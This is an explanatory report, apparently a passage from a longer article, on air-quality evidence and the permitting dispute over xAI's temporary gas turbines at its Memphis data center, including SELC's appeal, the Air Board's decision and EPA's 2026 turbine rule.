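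The county planned to open a monitor in Riverview on July 1, 2026, which would help track ozone in the southwest. Under the plan, it would measure only ozone and carbon monoxide, not NOx directly. It would also open a year after xAI had begun removing the temporary turbines, too late to measure the air while all 35 were on site.

### Nitrogen dioxide from space

At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, looked for changes in nitrogen dioxide using two satellite instruments, NASA's TEMPO and the European Space Agency's TROPOMI, which estimate levels of the gas from the sunlight it absorbs. After adjusting for weather, they found that average levels in South Memphis were 3 percent higher after June 2024 than before. The highest hourly reading rose by 79 percent immediately around the data center and by 9 percent in Boxtown.

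Sun argued that peaks indicate health risks better than averages do, since high concentrations are more harmful. But the maximum is an unstable measure because a single unusual hour can determine it. TEMPO had also been collecting data for less than a year before the turbines arrived, so it had less time to record an extreme hour before their arrival than after it. And satellites measure the gas through a column of air, while people breathe only the air at the bottom.

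Fu and Sun said the changes were probably caused by xAI and greater use of the Allen power plant together, and that traffic may have contributed. xAI could also be partly responsible for Allen's extra output, since the company's 150 MW grid supply equals about 13 percent of the plant's capacity. The satellite results are the best evidence that nitrogen dioxide rose near the factory, but they are weaker evidence of how much of that rise the turbines caused. The increase in Boxtown was small.

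### The University of Memphis model

The main study in xAI's favor comes from the University of Memphis, where Chunrong Jia, lead author of the 2013 cancer-risk study, modeled how the turbines' exhaust would spread. *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, published in The Conversation, concludes that the turbines added little pollution in Boxtown or Riverview. The researchers calculated that fine particles would rise by about 1 percent and nitrogen dioxide would remain well below federal standards.

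But they modeled only the 15 permanent turbines, so their results can't show how xAI's turbines affected air quality in 2024 and early 2025. Hardiman reported in *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality* that Jia used xAI's application for those 15, and the researchers' input of 94 tons of carbon monoxide a year matches the permit for them. The 35 uncontrolled turbines could emit 11 to 24 times as much NOx as the permit allows, so the model's low nitrogen dioxide result does not apply to them. Young's administration had requested the work, which Jia did without pay. TIME reported that Jia acknowledged "huge uncertainty" in the modeling.

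The researchers also compared satellite estimates of fine particles before and after September 1, 2024, and found no significant change. But turbines were already on the site in June 2024, so part of the "before" period may have included their exhaust. The researchers wrote that two days of laboratory tests in June 2025 closely matched their predictions. These were apparently the city's tests, and every Boxtown result was too low for the laboratory to report. Those results are consistent with the researchers' model, but also with many other models.

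The study therefore reasonably supports xAI's claim that the permitted turbines have a small effect on Boxtown, provided they meet their limits.

### Monitors in the neighborhoods

Memphis Community Against Pollution and the research group CEEJH put low-cost PurpleAir sensors in Boxtown, the Westwood/Whitehaven area and Southaven. From November 11, 2025, to March 11, 2026, fine particles exceeded 9 micrograms per cubic meter, the annual federal standard, in 62 percent of monitored hours across the three places. The average in Westwood/Whitehaven was above 15 (Stephenson, 2026, *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed*).

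The Health Department objected that four months of winter data can't show whether an area meets an annual standard. It also told the Tennessee Lookout that PurpleAir sensors can read too high in cold, humid weather and that no official monitor in the Memphis area had exceeded federal standards in 2026. The researchers replied that they had tested the sensors beside official monitors for a month and used the Environmental Protection Agency's correction formula. They also pointed out that the nearest county monitor is 15 to 20 miles from some South Memphis neighborhoods.

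The corrected readings are a good reason to suspect a particle pollution problem, but not to attribute it to Colossus 1. The sensors were installed after xAI had removed the unpermitted turbines, so there are no earlier readings to compare. The highest readings came from Westwood/Whitehaven, although Boxtown is closer to the factory. The researchers planned to include wind data in a later report, and that data could help locate the sources.

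No published study appears to compare illness in Boxtown before and after the turbines arrived. The health study that SELC (2026) released in February estimated the effects of 41 turbines that xAI proposed for Southaven, Mississippi. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) also concerned turbines for Colossus 2, not the ones at the former Electrolux factory.

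## Whether the turbines needed a permit

xAI ran gas turbines at the former factory for more than a year before it had an air permit for any of them. Its defense was that they were temporary. In August 2024, a source close to the company told The Daily Memphian that the site could run them "by right for 364 days." Nothing on paper seems to have supported this at the time. On August 1, the Health Department had told SELC that it held no permit applications for the address and no notes of meetings about xAI, according to *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), the letter that SELC sent the department for four local groups later that month.

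### The 364-day theory

Anyone who installs a stationary source of air pollution in Shelby County needs a construction permit first, and then an operating permit to run it. Movable engines, such as those in construction equipment, can be legally classed as nonroad engines instead. Manufacturers must certify that nonroad engines meet federal emission standards, but users don't need a permit. A portable engine can qualify only if it stays at one site for less than 12 months, which is probably where the 364 days came from.

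The Health Department first put this theory in writing on July 2, 2025, the day it issued xAI's permit. In a letter to SELC, quoted in *xAI Colossus Memphis*, it said that temporary turbines of any size were nonroad engines. It also argued that the permit rules do not cover temporary work that falls short of "beginning actual construction."

This view has some merit. Turbines are a kind of internal combustion engine, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency has acknowledged that it could in theory regulate them as nonroad engines (EPA 2026). It already treated temporary piston engines leniently, and these tend to pollute more than turbines for the same amount of power. According to the Tri-State Defender, the department's lawyer also said that EPA had told the department in several discussions that temporary turbines needed no permit. xAI's lawyer said the law was not at all clear.

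### Why SELC says the theory fails

SELC relies on the Clean Air Act's definition of a nonroad engine, which requires that the engine "is not subject to standards promulgated under section 7411." These are the New Source Performance Standards, federal emission limits for new industrial equipment. One set covers turbines that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour, enough to generate about 1 MW. An SMT-130 burns about 155 million Btu an hour and the small Caterpillar units burn about 60 million, so every known model at the site was far above the threshold.

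The standards cover only "stationary" turbines, but EPA defines that word broadly. A turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while it works, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability." A large turbine on a trailer is therefore subject to the standards, so it can't be a nonroad engine, even if it leaves the site within a year.

The Act links the condition about standards to an earlier one, that the engine is not used in a motor vehicle, with the word "or," so a literal reader could argue that an engine has to meet only one of the two. EPA's regulation rules out that reading because it excludes any engine that a performance standard covers. According to the appeal that SELC later filed, the Health Department quoted the regulation in its own defense but omitted that exclusion.

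The two sides therefore disagree about whether the need for a permit depends on how long a turbine stays or on its size. SELC's reading is better, because a large turbine that leaves within 12 months avoids one of the regulation's exclusions but still falls under another. The department's argument about construction is also weak, since the state rules that the county adopted define construction to include installation.

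EPA staff couldn't change the regulation by giving informal advice, though their advice could explain the department's mistake. No written version of it appears to be public. The department also cited a rule that EPA proposed in December 2024, but EPA wrote in that proposal that its standards apply to portable turbines and would generally cover temporary ones.

Some turbines may have exceeded even the 364-day limit. SELC's inventory lists 14 of the Caterpillar units on June 12, 2024, and four of the same model on July 1, 2025, 384 days later. If any of those four had been there the whole time, it had stayed too long to count as a nonroad engine under the department's theory. The inventory doesn't show whether xAI swapped the machines between those dates.

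### From the first complaint to the permit

In its letter of August 26, 2024, SELC was more cautious than in its later statements. It was certain only about the four SMT-130s then on the site, because it could not identify the smaller turbines. It asked the Health Department to investigate and, if xAI had no permit, to order it to shut down the turbines until it got one. The department had given a cotton gin company such an order in 2021. Under the county's air code, the health officer "shall issue a notice to correct the violation" when there is evidence of one.

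The health department did not shut the turbines down. "We were hopeful that the health department would step in," SELC's Patrick Anderson told Floodlight in *'A different set of rules'*. "That never happened." According to Wittenberg's *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (2025), xAI applied for a permit early in 2025, about six months after the turbines started running. The application, from xAI's affiliate CTC Property LLC, covered only the 15 turbines that were to stay.

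On June 17, 2025, the NAACP sent Musk, xAI, CTC Property LLC and another affiliate a notice of intent to sue, which the Clean Air Act requires before private groups can sue to enforce its rules in federal court. There appears to be no public record that the NAACP filed a suit over the Memphis turbines. The suit it filed in April 2026 concerns the turbines in Southaven.

The Health Department issued the permit 15 days after the notice and said xAI had met all the applicable rules, the Tri-State Defender reported. Besides the SCR and annual limits described above, the permit requires xAI to report to the department twice a year and caps startups and shutdowns each year, according to Particle.news' *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site*. The cap matters because SCR is less effective during startup. Belanger's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*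 (2025) reports that the permit expires on January 2, 2027.

The permit sets no hourly limit on NOx and does not require instruments that measure NOx in the exhaust continuously, and SELC objected to both omissions. The department's draft permit for comparable turbines at TVA's Allen power plant required continuous monitoring and set limits averaged over three hours. xAI has to add up its NOx emissions each month and compare the total for the past 12 months with the cap. A few hours of very high emissions would barely change that total but could matter a good deal to people downwind.

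### The appeal

On July 16, 2025, SELC appealed to the Air Board on behalf of the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green. SELC asked the board to declare that large turbines cannot be nonroad engines and to cancel the permit (NAACP, 2025). It also asked the board to cancel the department's written decision on nonroad engines, arguing that under this decision "nothing is stopping xAI from installing additional unpermitted turbines at any time."

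The second ground of the appeal was that the department had issued the wrong kind of permit. The department had treated the site as new, with no existing sources of pollution. A new plant of this type counts as a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of any one regulated pollutant a year. The 15 permitted turbines could emit only about 87 tons of NOx a year, so the department classed them as a minor source.

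But at least 11 of the 22 or more turbines on the site that day fell outside the permit. The appeal estimated that those 11 alone could emit at least 560 tons of NOx a year, more than twice the threshold for a major source. It argued that the site was therefore already a major source, and that the permit should have treated the 15 turbines as a major modification. A much smaller increase in emissions triggers strict review at an existing major source than at a new plant.

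A major modification would have required emission limits based on the best available control technology and an analysis of the effect on air quality. Meeting these requirements would have been difficult in Memphis, where ozone already exceeded the federal standard. xAI said it would soon remove the extra turbines, but the plan did not lower their potential to emit, because no permit limited how long they could run.

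This argument depends on the first one. If the 11 turbines were nonroad engines, their emissions would not count toward the site's total, and the department would have been right to treat the site as new. If they were stationary, the permit was probably the wrong type.

The department's theory also had the odd result that a turbine could change legal category without being moved. The new permit apparently covered up to 11 of the turbines on the site that day, so they would have been nonroad engines one day and part of a stationary source the next.

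### The Air Board's decision

The Air Board heard the appeal on December 15, 2025, in a seven-hour session at the University of Memphis. xAI and the Health Department asked the board to dismiss the case. It voted 6 to 1 to do so, with L. Yu Lin opposed.

Accounts differ on the board's reason. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, the board found the dispute moot because xAI had removed the unpermitted turbines, leaving nothing to decide. The Tri-State Defender also reported that the removal counted in xAI's favor, but that most members agreed with its lawyer that the rules were ill-defined. The Memphis Flyer reported that EPA's advice had persuaded the board that the permit met the legal requirements. SELC called the outcome "a dismissal without consideration of the law on the merits."

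If mootness was the reason, SELC's description is fair. Mootness would also be a weak reason to dismiss the whole appeal. Removing the turbines ended the immediate complaint, but it didn't show that the department had issued the right type of permit in July, and it left in place a policy that would let xAI bring in more turbines without a permit. Some board members seem to have had doubts too. *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (Hardiman, 2025) reported that the decision might come with a change in policy.

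### EPA's new turbine rule

On January 15, 2026, the EPA published new performance standards for turbines. In a statement released by the NAACP (2026), SELC and its clients said the rule confirmed that large turbines need permits even if they are temporary. They asked the Air Board to make sure the Health Department changed its policy.

The rule largely supports them on the law as it stood. EPA wrote that it had historically regulated turbines, including portable ones, as stationary sources, and that turbines covered by its standards were therefore not nonroad engines. It had considered exempting temporary turbines from the standards but decided against it. EPA had no emission standards for turbines as nonroad engines, so an exemption could have left temporary turbines "subject to no emission standards at all." The Health Department's theory would also have left the Memphis turbines without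 emission standards.

But the rule also makes temporary turbines easier to use. It creates a category for turbines that stay at one site for up to 24 months, twice as long as EPA first suggested. They may emit up to 25 parts per million of NOx, while the limit is 15 for a new turbine of the SMT-130's size that runs most of the year. They don't need selective catalytic reduction. The owner must keep the manufacturer's certification but has to test each turbine only once every five years, according to EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026).

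A company can't get around the category's 24-month limit by replacing one temporary turbine with another, and moving a turbine within the site does not restart the 24 months. A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status for the whole period, so its owner may have violated the ordinary standards from the first day.

EPA also prepared a wider exemption, under which portable turbines will fall outside the stationary standards if EPA later writes nonroad standards for them and they meet them. Writing those standards would take a separate rulemaking, as Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) notes. Some commenters had warned EPA about the effect on air quality of gathering many temporary turbines in one place, as xAI had done in Memphis.

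| Approach | Permit before installation | Federal NOx limit | Longest stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health Department's theory | No | None | 364 days |
| EPA's temporary category | Yes, under state or local rules | 25 parts per million | 24 months |
| EPA's possible nonroad category | No | Not yet written | Not yet written |

Under the current rule, a company in xAI's position could install turbines without catalysts and run them for two years if they met the 25 ppm limit, but it would have to apply for a permit first. EPA encouraged local agencies to speed up permitting with general permits, which set the same terms for many similar sources. A fleet as large as the one in Memphis could still be a major source, although EPA allows agencies to leave temporary emissions out of part of the air-quality review.

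### The Southaven ruling

A federal court rejected a similar exemption for xAI's turbines in Southaven on October 30, 2026. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company in July 2025 that turbines on trailers would need no permit if they stayed for less than 12 months. Judge Debra Brown held that this view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In her opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she concluded that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan. The ruling lets the NAACP's case continue but does not find xAI liable. It also doesn't bind the Air Board or a court in Tennessee, which would have to apply the Memphis area's own plan. But Brown relied on federal rules that Mississippi had adopted, and SELC's argument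 in Memphis also relies on federal definitions. Her holding on the regulator's advice is also unfavorable to the Health Department, whose defense relies heavily on what EPA staff reportedly told it.

### What happened to the Memphis permit

The Air Board's decision does not seem to have gone to court. *xAI Colossus Memphis* reported no known petition as of May 2026, and there appears to be no public record of one since. The county does not appear to have announced a new policy on temporary turbines. As of May, EPA had not opened an enforcement case over the Memphis turbines.

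xAI has meanwhile applied to replace the permit. In a notice dated April 7, 2026, the Shelby County Health Department announced that CTC Property LLC wanted to convert its construction permit into an operating permit for 12 turbines. The new permit would add requirements from EPA's 2026 rule. The department said it did not expect a significant effect on air quality and intended to approve the request after 30 days of public comment. As of early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that it had done so, and the construction permit had less than a month left to run.
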